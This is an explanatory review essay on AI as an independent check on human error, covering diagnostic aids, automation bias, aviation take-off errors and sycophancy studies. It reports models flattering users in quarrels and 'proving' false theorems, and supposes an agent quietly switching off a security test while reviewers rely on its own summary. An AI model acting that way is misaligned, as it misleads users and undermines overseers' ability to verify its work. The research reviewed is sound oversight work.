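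Clinicians usually describe a case better than members of the public do, so the size of the gap in that study probably doesn't carry over to clinics. Clinicians may also leave things out for different reasons. Someone at home might not mention a swollen calf because she doesn't know it could matter to her breathing. The breathless woman's doctor knows it could, but he has already attributed the swelling to heart failure.

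## Does it help if the AI goes first or sees the raw evidence?

The breathless woman's doctor has already attributed her swollen calf to heart failure by the time he consults an AI. Designers can try to work around this by having the AI make suggestions before the doctor has a diagnosis, or by giving it evidence the doctor hasn't selected.

### Suggestions before the first question

Doctors form their first hypotheses within seconds of starting a consultation. They use most diagnostic aids much later, if at all. In a trial of Isabel, an aid that doctors had to open themselves, junior doctors sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time.

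An online experiment with 297 GPs in England tested earlier decision support. Each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness. In every case, a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms. One patient, for example, had a pulmonary embolism that could be mistaken for a chest infection. The GPs read a short introduction and then asked a researcher questions by phone. The researcher chose the answers from a prepared list.

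One group of the GPs worked unaided. A second group saw a list of possible diagnoses, 17 on average, before they asked anything. The researchers drew up each list from the patient's age, sex, risk factors, medical history and main complaint, and the correct diagnosis was always on it. A third group gave a diagnosis first, and then saw the diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out. The unaided GPs got 63% of cases right, compared with 69% for those who saw the list early and 65% for those who saw it late. Only the gain from the early list was statistically significant. The researchers report comparing each list with no list, but not the two lists with each other, so the advantage of early over late suggestions is less certain than it looks.

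*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015) repeated the experiment with 150 family physicians in Greece. The odds of a correct diagnosis were 67% higher with the early list than without it, and 40% higher in the two countries combined. In both countries, doctors who got the list late rarely changed their first diagnosis.

The early list then became part of the record system that led 34 GPs to code more findings. When they used it with actors playing patients, their accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58%, without longer consultations or significantly more tests. The GPs always used the tool in their second session, so practice may have helped. The researchers found no significant improvement from one patient to the next within a session, but their estimates of 10% to 13% higher odds of a correct diagnosis with each successive patient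 are too imprecise to rule out a practice effect.

The software produces a list like this before the GP has an opinion to report, so the GP's opinion can't distort it, though the patient's record and stated complaint still can. The breathless woman's record mentions heart failure, but a list of 17 causes of breathlessness would very probably include a pulmonary embolism as well. Reading the list would remind her doctor that a clot is a possible cause, but he couldn't learn from it whether she has one.

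It isn't clear why the reminder works. In the English experiment, GPs with the early list asked no more questions and took no longer than those without it. *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning* (Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues, 2022) reports three online experiments that looked for a mechanism and found no clear one. In the first, GPs changed their initial diagnosis in 50% of cases with a list and 47% without. In the second, GPs could request up to seven further facts, all meant to be neutral. They requested 4.4 on average with a list and 4.2 without, and rated the facts as slightly more supportive of their own diagnosis when they had the list.

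Kourtidis and colleagues suspected that GPs were looking for their own diagnosis on the list and taking its presence as confirmation. In the third experiment, they removed the most likely diagnosis from the list. GPs who had started with that diagnosis then changed it in 18.9% of cases, compared with 9.4% when it was on the list. But GPs with no list had changed it in 18% of cases, so the shortened list was no better than having no list. The GPs' initial certainty mattered more, as those who were surer at the start requested fewer facts and changed their minds less often.

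In these three experiments, unlike the earlier ones, the GPs had to type in a diagnosis and rate their certainty before they saw the list of suggestions. This may explain the weak results, because they had already committed themselves. A doctor who already suspects heart failure and then finds it on a list may only become more confident.

### Which of them answers first?

An LLM can analyze a full case as well as list reminders, so the order also affects what information the model has about the doctor's opinion. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the AI go first with having it go second, in a study of 70 US physicians, nearly all internists. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes with a customized version of GPT-4.

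In the AI-first group, 27 physicians pasted in the case and could read the model's five diagnoses and seven next steps before writing their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered with ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted in the case and their answers, read the model's analysis, and either revised their answers or kept them. In both groups, the system could also produce a summary that compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticized each one.

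The average score was 85% with the AI first, 82% with the AI second and 75% with ordinary resources alone. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. The AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, when only the final diagnosis and next steps were counted. The model's own answers scored 87%, not significantly different from either group.

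Graders used a 19-point scale that gave credit for plausible alternatives as well as the correct diagnosis, and for listing the evidence for and against each one, so these percentages are not rates of correct diagnosis. The study also had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the AI-second group's answers before they consulted the model, so some of the improvement to 82% may come from a second look at the case.

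Everett and colleagues had told the model to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts made them doubt that it did, so they examined 58 cases, half from each group, which produced the figures that Amoei and colleagues cite. When the model went second, its supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases. To estimate how much overlap would occur by chance, they compared the lists the model wrote when it went first with physicians' diagnoses of the same vignettes. All three matched in only 3% of cases. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

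This is good evidence that the model's second answer wasn't independent, but it doesn't show that the answer was worse, because nobody scored whether the shared diagnoses were correct. If a physician had thought of the right disease and the model had not, borrowing from the physician's list would have improved the model's answer. The model could also give five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the physician's and still add the right one. The sample came from only two vignettes, which the researchers examined after noticing the pattern. Lopez and colleagues found better evidence of harm. In their study, GPT-4o missed the diagnosis more often after reading the reasoning of real clinicians who had missed it.

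Software could prevent this by withholding the physician's answer until the model has given its own. That should be more dependable than telling the model that the physician is unsure or filtering its answers over repeated runs, because an opinion the model hasn't received can't influence its answer. Some physicians in the AI-second group may have withheld their answers by accident, since a few departed from the instructions, for example by pasting in only the case.

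In a clinic, though, withholding the doctor's opinion would solve only part of the problem. Everyone in the trial used the same prepared cases, which included the history, examination and test results. If the breathless woman's doctor leaves out his diagnosis but sends his own note, the model still starts from his description, "swelling of both ankles". To go first usefully, the model would have to work from information that exists before he examines her, such as her vital signs, her old records or her own account of her symptoms. The triage entry also exists by then, but it already mentions heart failure.

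### When the doctor follows the AI

If the AI answers first, the doctor's opinion can't influence it, but its answer can influence the doctor. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the clearest evidence of this risk, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. All of them could see the mammograms, so access to the raw evidence did not protect them.

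Training may not be enough to prevent this. In the trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions in which the researchers had planted serious errors, and it had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than the group that received error-free suggestions. Because the errors were planted, the trial doesn't measure how often physicians would receive bad advice in practice.

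Doctors who give an answer before they see the AI's can still abandon it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of an important 25% threshold. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those assessments and gave up a correct answer in 38. Time pressure didn't make the experts give up correct answers more often, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse.

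References can make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians got 70.8% of answers right unaided and 82.6% with an LLM. When they disagreed with an incorrect answer from the model, they resisted it 92% of the time if none of its cited sources supported it, but only 35% if at least one did. Supporting sources also raised their acceptance of correct advice from 34% to 77%. The physicians judged whether a source supported the answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

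A doctor's willingness to change an answer is useful when the advice is good. In Everett and colleagues' AI-second group, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians consulted the model and fell in 12. In the AI-first group, a physician caught an error in the model's output, which described a patient as having a fever although her recorded temperature was 99.6°F (37.6°C), below the usual threshold. The physician could correct this because the case gave the temperature, not just the model's description of it.

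### An assistant that listens during the visit

Having the AI go first doesn't help with findings the doctor never writes down. An assistant that processes the conversation live has the patient's words whether or not the doctor records them. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested such an assistant with 13 Spanish family doctors. Each doctor held 20 spoken consultations with AI-simulated patients, whose conditions the researchers had chosen to be difficult. In 140 randomly selected consultations, the doctor saw the assistant's suggested diagnoses, questions and examinations on screen. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and its suggestions were hidden.

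Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, their answers included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The improvement in their first choice alone was smaller and not statistically significant. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer. Doctors without it couldn't look anything up, though they could in an ordinary clinic, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

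In the background runs, the doctor did not see the AI's suggestions. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong in these runs, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error 40% of the time. When the doctor could see the suggestion, the figure was 57%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The published counts can also be used to estimate how often the doctor was right when the AI was wrong. The middle row of this table comes from taking all the cases the doctor got right and subtracting those the AI also got right. This assumes that two answers counted as matching whenever both were correct.

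| Doctor's first diagnosis | AI hidden from doctor | AI visible to doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) |
| Same wrong answer as the AI | 19 of 47 (40%) | 29 of 51 (57%) |

When the AI was hidden, the doctors' first diagnosis was wrong in 59 consultations, and the AI was right in 26 of them. Its catch rate was 44%, lower than its 61% accuracy across all 120 consultations. A clinic that judged the AI by its overall accuracy would have overestimated how many of the doctors' mistakes it could correct.

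These counts can't show how much of the overlap came from the doctors' questions. The assistant's only input was the conversation the doctor led, so it would have missed whatever the doctor didn't ask about. But the cases were also difficult, and both the doctor and the AI would have gotten some of them wrong even with all the facts. To separate these causes, researchers could give the same AI the complete case and see how many of its errors disappeared.

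The simulation may also exaggerate the doctors' influence on the input. The simulated patients were told to answer only what they were asked, whereas in practice the breathless woman might mention unprompted that it hurts to breathe in. On the other hand, the simulator supplied examination findings on request, so a doctor couldn't misjudge a swollen calf. In a real consultation, the assistant would depend on the doctor's description of the calf.

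There is little sign that the assistant's suggested questions filled gaps in its own input. Its main suggestion was right in 64% of consultations when doctors could see its prompts and 61% when they couldn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Histories and images without the doctor

A chatbot could interview the patient before the doctor does, so the doctor's suspicion wouldn't shape the questions. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) provides some evidence on what doctors do with a chatbot's assessment. The researchers compared doctors' notes on patients who had used the chatbot, PreA, with notes on patients who hadn't. A program designed to tell the two sets apart performed close to chance, and the notes didn't differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

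The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors didn't simply adopt the chatbot's conclusions. This is reassuring about automation bias, but it also means the notes contain no detectable sign that the chatbot improved the doctors' diagnoses. If an AI interview reveals that the breathless woman has pain when she breathes in, it will help her only if the doctor acts on it.

An AI interviewer can also take a poor history. It may pursue its first hypothesis as a doctor would, and some of the models that Zuo and colleagues tested did badly with patients who were attached to a wrong diagnosis. Bean and colleagues found that people often left relevant details out of their descriptions to a chatbot. The breathless woman may open by saying that her heart failure is back. A chatbot can ask whether one leg is more swollen than the other, but it can't look, and it needs audio or video to detect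 that she is struggling to finish her sentences.

Software that reads scans directly doesn't depend on a person's description of them. It can still make some of the same errors as radiologists, as it did in the Australian breast screening study by Jiang and colleagues. But the two AI models in that study found about four-fifths of the visible cancers that both radiologists had missed.

Keeping the doctor's opinion from an image reader can also mean withholding the patient's history, which can help with an unclear image. A correct history helped people read ECGs in the experiment by Hatala, Norman and Brooks. One solution would be to have the software read the image alone and record its answer, then read it again with the history. If the two answers differed, the doctor would know that the history had caused the change.

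### Taking the framing out of the question

If the AI has to work from a person's description, another program could first rewrite the description in neutral language. *Green Shielding* (Li, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,697 questions that patients had sent to an online medical service. An LLM turned each question into a short third-person case summary that left out emotional language, irrelevant details and requests for reassurance or treatment, and ended with "What is the most likely diagnosis?" Five models answered both the original and the rewritten questions.

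To score the answers, the researchers had three other models draw up lists of plausible, highly likely and safety-critical diagnoses for each patient. Safety-critical diagnoses are dangerous conditions that a doctor would want to rule out, such as a pulmonary embolism. After the rewriting, a larger share of the models' suggestions were plausible, but they made fewer suggestions and missed more of the important ones. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, the model whose answers changed most on every measure shown, and for Gemini 3 Flash:

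| Measure | GPT-5-mini, original | GPT-5-mini, rewritten | Gemini 3 Flash, original | Gemini 3 Flash, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that were plausible | 78.1% | 87.9% | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Highly likely diagnoses included | 74.3% | 50.8% | 67.9% | 54.5% |
| Safety-critical diagnoses included | 44.3% | 25.3% | 34.0% | 28.5% |
| Diagnoses per answer | 7.5 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Answers admitting they lacked information | 94.6% | 22.5% | 59.2% | 14.3% |

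The result in the last row is particularly bad for an AI meant to catch human error. A response stating that more information is needed gives the user a reason to look again, and such responses were much less common after the rewriting.

But the rewriting changed more than the framing. Asking for "the most likely diagnosis" invites a short, confident answer, which may account for much of the loss. When Li and colleagues neutralized only the content, the answers barely changed. Changing the format or tone had a larger effect. Li and colleagues also kept any diagnosis the patient had suggested, in the form "the patient wonders if", so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a program removed the user's guess. A fairer test would ask the same open question, such as "What could explain this?", in both versions.

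Two clinicians also independently checked 50 of the reference lists and agreed that 20% lacked at least one safety-critical diagnosis. When the researchers instructed GPT-4.1-mini to include dangerous possibilities, it did so more often, but its average answer to the rewritten questions grew from 3.8 diagnoses to 8.4. A doctor may stop reading a list that long before reaching a dangerous diagnosis such as pulmonary embolism.

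Even perfect rewriting of a doctor's notes can't restore a symptom the doctor left out. In a pilot experiment with exam questions, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 59.9% to 38.0% when they removed the symptom history, but only to 49.2% when they added a user's belief that contradicted the model's usual answer. On a harder set of questions, the two changes reduced accuracy by about the same amount. So a hospital that removes doctors' opinions from their notes may still leave the larger problem, missing information, in place.

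### Comparing the designs

Each design removes a different human influence from the AI's input, and each can also discard something the AI could have used:

| Design | What it removes | What can still mislead the AI | Useful knowledge it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses before questioning | The doctor's questions and opinion | The record and stated complaint | Everything the doctor finds out later |
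| AI answers first, from the doctor's note | The doctor's stated opinion | Wrong or missing findings in the note | The doctor's overall impression of the patient |
| Live listening | The doctor's choice of what to write down | The doctor's choice of questions | What the doctor sees or feels but doesn't mention |
| AI takes the history | The doctor's choice of questions | The patient's beliefs and the AI's own questions | Follow-up questions prompted by the patient's appearance |
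| AI reads the image | The doctor's reading of the image | A hard image, or the wrong choice of scan | The history that explains an unusual finding |
| Neutral rewriting | Tone and mixed requests | Every false or missing fact | Urgency and, in Li and colleagues' test, admissions of uncertainty |

If the doctor and the AI each recorded a diagnosis before seeing the other's, neither first answer would be influenced by the other. Neither group in Everett and colleagues' trial worked this way. Physicians in the AI-first group could see the model's answer, and the model in the AI-second group usually received the physician's. Zöller and colleagues did keep the physicians' and models' answers separate, and found that combining a physician's list of diagnoses with a model's gave better results than either alone.

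Sealing the answers takes little extra time, since the AI can work while the doctor does. But the AI's first answer will leave out what the doctor knows from the bedside. If he has treated the breathless woman before and thinks she looks just as she did during her last flare-up, that is evidence for heart failure. He could give it to the AI afterwards, preferably as an observation and not just as a diagnosis. Both first answers should stay on record, so that a later change doesn't erase the disagreement.

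The doctor then has to decide what to do when he and the AI disagree. Suppose that each gets 10 of 100 cases wrong, and their errors are independent. On average, he alone will be wrong in nine cases, the AI alone in nine, and both in one. If he always accepts the AI's answer, he will correct nine mistakes but make nine new ones, and if he always keeps his own, the AI changes nothing. He gains only by finding out who is right in those 18 cases, which usually means collecting more evidence. For the breathless woman, he could start by comparing her calves for swelling.

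Having the doctor and the AI each record an answer before seeing the other's helps only if the AI disagrees with the doctor. If both answers are based on the doctor's note, and the note records "swelling of both ankles", they may well agree on heart failure. The method works best when the AI also has a source the doctor didn't write, such as the patient's own account of the past fortnight or the nurse's observation that one leg is larger than the other.

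## Does the same problem arise outside medicine?

On 20 March 2009, the crew of an Emirates Airbus A340 took off from Melbourne Airport using settings calculated for an aircraft about 100 tonnes lighter. The aircraft's own computer held the right take-off weight, which they could have used to correct the mistake. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traces the error in *Tailstrike and runway overrun* (2011).

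The computer gave the weight as 361.9 tonnes. The crew meant to add a tonne for last-minute changes and enter 362.9 into a laptop that calculates take-off speeds, flap setting and engine thrust, but the first officer typed 262.9. The laptop returned speeds and thrust for an aircraft 100 tonnes lighter. The first officer copied the weight and the results onto the flight plan, and the captain entered the results into the aircraft's computer.

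When the first officer tried to raise the nose, the aircraft was going too slowly to lift off, and its tail struck the runway. The captain called for full thrust. The aircraft ran past the end of the runway, took off from the grass beyond, and hit a light and several antennae. The crew dumped fuel over the bay and landed safely.

### Five checks on one number

The crew's procedures included several checks between the typing error and the take-off:

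| Check | What it compared | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Captain reviews the laptop | The entries on its screen | He missed the error, probably because of distractions |
| Crew compare weights aloud | Aircraft's computer (361.9) with laptop (262.9) | They skipped it |
| Crew compare take-off settings | Aircraft's computer with flight plan | The figures matched |
| First officer reads out both weights | Aircraft's computer (361.9) with flight plan (262.9) | He misread the second as 326.9, then "corrected" it to 362.9 |
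| Crew compare a speed that depends mainly on weight | Aircraft's computer (265 knots) with laptop (225 knots) | The captain accepted it |

Comparing the take-off settings could not have revealed the error, because both sets of figures came from the laptop's calculation. The two weight comparisons and the speed comparison could have revealed it, because the aircraft's computer had not taken its weight from the laptop. The speeds should have agreed within 2 knots, and the ATSB suggests that the captain may have missed the 40-knot difference because both numbers ended in 5. The first officer thought he had only miscopied the weight, so he changed it on the flight plan, which then showed the right weight beside speeds calculated from the wrong one.

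The accident is only partly an example of a checker that inherits a mistake, because the crew had independent information and didn't use it properly. A simple program would easily have detected the difference between 265 and 225, but only if it had received both numbers. A second laptop given only the typed weight would have repeated the error, much as a flawed specification can mislead programmers who work separately.

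The incorrect weight, 262.9 tonnes, also looked plausible, as "swelling of both ankles" does in a woman with heart failure. These pilots flew at such a wide range of weights that, according to ATSB, the resulting speeds and settings weren't enough to alert them to a gross error.

Measuring the aircraft's acceleration along the runway would have provided a check independent of anything the crew typed. At a given thrust, acceleration is inversely proportional to mass. If we ignore drag and friction, an aircraft of 361.9 tonnes with thrust set for 262.9 tonnes accelerates at 73% of the expected rate (262.9 ÷ 361.9). Even if the expected rate had come from the same faulty calculation, the measured rate would have been lower. But airlines' take-off procedures didn't require crews to monitor acceleration, and the crew had no display of the actual or required figure. They couldn't rely on feel either,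 because pilots often use reduced thrust and normal acceleration varies a lot between take-offs.

Australian Transport Safety Bureau and French researchers found that serious events involving wrong take-off figures had occurred at least once a year over two decades. The worst, at Halifax in Canada in 2004, killed all seven crew of a Boeing 747 freighter.

### Proofs of false theorems

Someone who asks an AI to prove a theorem is also giving it the premise that the theorem is true. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested what models do when that premise is false. They had GPT-5-mini turn problems from 2025 mathematics competitions into plausible false statements. A medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad then refined the statements and discarded the poor ones, which left 504. For example, one problem originally asked for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial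 has a nonreal root, and the altered version asked for a proof that it has none.

GPT-5 produced a "proof" of the false statement in 29.0% of cases and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.2%. On the problems that required full proofs, GPT-5 did this 21.5% of the time when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. This is a drawback in a checker, since people are more likely to need help with problems that are hard for the model too. The size of the gap varied by model, and for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the two rates were within a percentage point of each other.

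*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports a harder test with newer models. Its 87 false statements came from the abstracts of recent mathematics papers, altered so that they contradicted the papers' results. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or admitted that it couldn't prove it. The same models also took the 2026 USA Math Olympiad, where the statements to be proved were true:

| Model | Olympiad score | False statements handled correctly |
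|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

GPT-5.4 wrote nearly perfect Olympiad proofs but still claimed to prove more than 60% of the false statements. The research statements are harder, but the model could have passed by answering that it had no proof. GPT-5.5 did far better, so this weakness may not last long.

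There is good reason to expect progress in mathematics, because whether a theorem is true depends only on its statement and the rules of mathematics, so the model already has everything it needs to find the mistake. If a user asks for a proof that every odd number greater than 1 is prime, the model can try 9. The search may be very long for a research statement, but a more capable model can carry it out without asking the user anything. Software such as Lean, which checks every step of a proof, adds a safeguard because it will reject any attempted proof of a false statement, but it can't detect when the user has written down a true theorem that isn't the one they meant.

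### One quarrel, two accounts

A person who asks an AI for advice about a quarrel usually gives it only one side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For every post, the forum's readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

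Missing information can't explain this result, because the readers saw the same one-sided posts and still found fault with the writers. These writers resemble the doctor who recorded the swollen calf correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. The test is much less informative about writers who leave out the damaging part of the story, because readers would probably side with them too, and their posts would then not enter a collection of posts whose writers were judged to be in the wrong.

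In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those whose AI tended to endorse their actions rated themselves about 25% more "in the right", and about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends, than those whose AI did not. They were therefore less likely to hear the other person's side afterwards, much as a doctor who feels sure that a patient has heart failure is less likely to order a scan.

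*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) adapts a test from *ELEPHANT* (2025) that pairs a post whose writer the forum had judged not at fault with the other party's version of the same quarrel. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner first. In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to go out for "a much-needed night" with colleagues. The model sees one version at a time and must give a verdict without an explanation. Klem and Peters counted how often it judged both people not at fault.

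DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both in 43% of 1,000 pairs on the consumer website and in 82.3% through the interface for software developers. Testing a model through one interface may therefore be a poor way to predict what people get through the other. On three other measures of social sycophancy, such as softening criticism, the four model families tested were generally more sycophantic on their consumer sites.

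Klem and Peters regard clearing both people as inconsistent, and it is inconsistent as a judgment of the quarrel itself. But each verdict may be a fair reading of the account the model received. The teenager mentions a bar and no dinner, and the mother mentions a night off that she badly needed. In the earlier example, two patients had the same note, so no reader could tell them apart. Here one event produces two different accounts, and a reader who has only one can't use the other to correct it. Because the model had to give a verdict, it also couldn't ask what the other person would say, which would often be the most sensible reply.

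*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation* (2026) uses a design that helps distinguish a model's deference to the user from the effect of lacking the other party's account. The model always receives both parties' versions of a dispute in full, and the researchers change only which party is labelled "me" and which version comes first, which gives 240 prompts from 60 disputes. If the verdict follows the label, the model is favouring the user. If it doesn't, but the same model clears each party when given only that party's version, the likely cause is the missing account. Better training could fix the favouritism, but it couldn't supply the missing account.

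Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked its Claude models what to do in their personal lives. An automatic grader classified Claude as sycophantic in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. A common form of sycophancy was agreeing, from the user's account alone, that the other person was in the wrong. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship conversations, and in a test on real ones, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Other changes between the two versions may have contributed to the drop.

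The improved model made better use of what users had already told it. When one user asked whether their text messages were clingy, Opus 4.7 said they weren't but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This is like noticing that a note about heart failure also mentions a recent hip operation. A model can't notice a fact that the user never mentioned, though it can ask for missing information or withhold judgment.

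An answer can use cautious language and still steer the user towards one interpretation or next step, according to *What Did They Mean?* (2026), a small study of how models interpret ambiguous social situations. Lawyers face a similar difficulty with clients. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of models in simulated legal consultations, found that models often adopt the client's unverified story and then use real legal knowledge to support it. A lawyer can check the story against contracts, messages and the other side's filings, but someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel at home rarely has anything like that to upload.

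### People who check AI with the help of AI

AI developers also need people to judge whether a model's answers are correct and its behaviour is safe, and they increasingly give those people an AI assistant. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind by having 1,918 sentences written by its Gemini models checked for factual accuracy. An AI rater searched the web, selected evidence and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict.

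The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences, and a majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' vote 71.3%. So the researchers used the raters' vote on those 280 sentences and the AI's answer on the rest. This gained about 30 correct answers and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

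They then gave the raters help from the same AI. Showing only its search results and quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. Raters did better with this evidence when the AI's hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. When they also saw its reasoning and verdict, they did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong. In a later round, when the raters had had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced their accuracy.

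*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, was less encouraging. It collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans and deceptive answers by AI systems. Groups of three unaided people were right on 62.5% of all items, but on only 36.7% of those that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. The people are the checkers here, so their catch rate was 36.7%, far below the 62.5% expected if their errors were independent of Sonnet's. When Sonnet suggested up to three answers, the catch rate fell to 20.6%. The comparison wasn't a randomized experiment, but there was a similar drop, from 36.2% to 21.8%, when a Gemini model gave a different form of help.

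Shi and colleagues found that someone who always knew whether to trust the people or Sonnet would have been right on 78.0% of items, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. The methods they tested for choosing between the two achieved almost none of that gain on average.

In Jain and colleagues' scheme, the AI started from the complete sentence and ran its own searches, so the human raters had no influence over its evidence. Many real reviewers would influence the AI's evidence by choosing what to show it. Suppose an AI agent changes a company's software overnight, and a reviewer suspects a fault in the payment code. She pastes that part of the agent's log into her assistant and asks whether it looks right. The assistant may check that part perfectly and still miss that the agent switched off a security test elsewhere.

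Combining verdicts by confidence could make this worse. Agreement between 50 runs shows how strongly the input points to one answer, but all 50 runs use the same incomplete input. If the breathless woman's note points clearly to heart failure, 48 of 50 runs might give that diagnosis, and at 96% confidence the case would never go to a second person. The scheme refers cases when the AI's confidence is low, and selective input can leave out the facts that would have lowered it.

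A small number of such cases would cancel the benefit. Suppose people had chosen the AI's evidence in Jain and colleagues' experiment, and their choices had made it confidently wrong on 60 of the 280 sentences it had been unsure about. If the human raters would have got 71.3% of those 60 right, the combined accuracy would fall from 89.3% to about 87.0%, which is lower than the AI achieved alone with its own searches.

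The reviewer could instead give her assistant the whole log and let it decide where to look. If the computer automatically recorded every command, the log would include the one that switched off the security test. But if the log were the agent's own summary of the night's work, the assistant would be relying on an account from the system it was supposed to check.

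## How can a hospital test whether its AI is an independent check?

A hospital can find out whether an AI shares its clinicians' blind spots only by comparing their answers on cases where the truth is known. The model's overall accuracy isn't enough, because it doesn't show whether the AI and the clinicians get the same cases wrong. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose a "paired-error audit", in which each hospital counts errors case by case before it adopts a model.

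Clinicians first record a diagnosis and plan without seeing anything from the model. The hospital then runs the model on the same information, using a fixed version that can't change during the audit. Evaluators score both answers against a reference standard chosen in advance, and sort each case by who was right. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, the counts are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
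|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 845 | 60 |
| Clinician wrong | 80 | 15 |

The clinicians are wrong on 95 cases (9.5%) and the model on 75 (7.5%), so:

shared errors expected if independent = 9.5% × 7.5% = 0.71% of cases

shared errors observed = 1.5% of cases, or 2.1 times as many

The same counts give the catch rate. The model is right on 80 of the clinicians' 95 errors, or 84%, compared with 92.5% of all cases. Amoei and colleagues also want hospitals to report a correlation coefficient, which here is only about 0.10 on a scale from −1 to 1. A hospital that looked only at the coefficient might conclude that the model's errors and the clinicians' errors were practically unrelated.

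### How many cases are enough?

With only 15 shared errors, chance could affect the shared error rate, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 2.5%. Amoei and colleagues suggest, as an example, rejecting a model if it shares more than 1.2 times as many errors with clinicians as expected if their errors were independent. The limit here is therefore 0.855%. The model fails because the whole interval is above that limit, though the lower end is only just above it.

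Passing the audit is much harder. For the whole interval to fall below the limit, the clinicians and the model could share at most two errors in 1,000 cases. At these error rates, they would be expected to share seven even if their errors were independent. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a pair with independent errors would pass 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Nearly all the other 1,000-case audits would be inconclusive, and the hospital would have to judge more cases or restrict where it used the model. For comparison, the 108 physicians in Korom and colleagues' study graded 5,666 visits. An audit of ordinary size can therefore detect heavy overlap but can seldom rule it out.

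The limit is also a poor measure of usefulness. The model in the example fails, yet it catches 84% of the clinicians' errors. A model that was right on only 70% of cases would pass if its errors were perfectly independent, but it would catch only 70%. Amoei and colleagues guard against this by also requiring a minimum accuracy. Still, a hospital with no other second reader might reasonably choose the model that failed, if it could control the harm from the model's own 60 errors.

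Amoei and colleagues say the limit on overlap should be stricter for serious mistakes, because overlap matters more for a pulmonary embolism than for a cold. But if serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, 1,000 cases will contain about ten examples, which is enough to notice a problem but far too few to measure the overlap.

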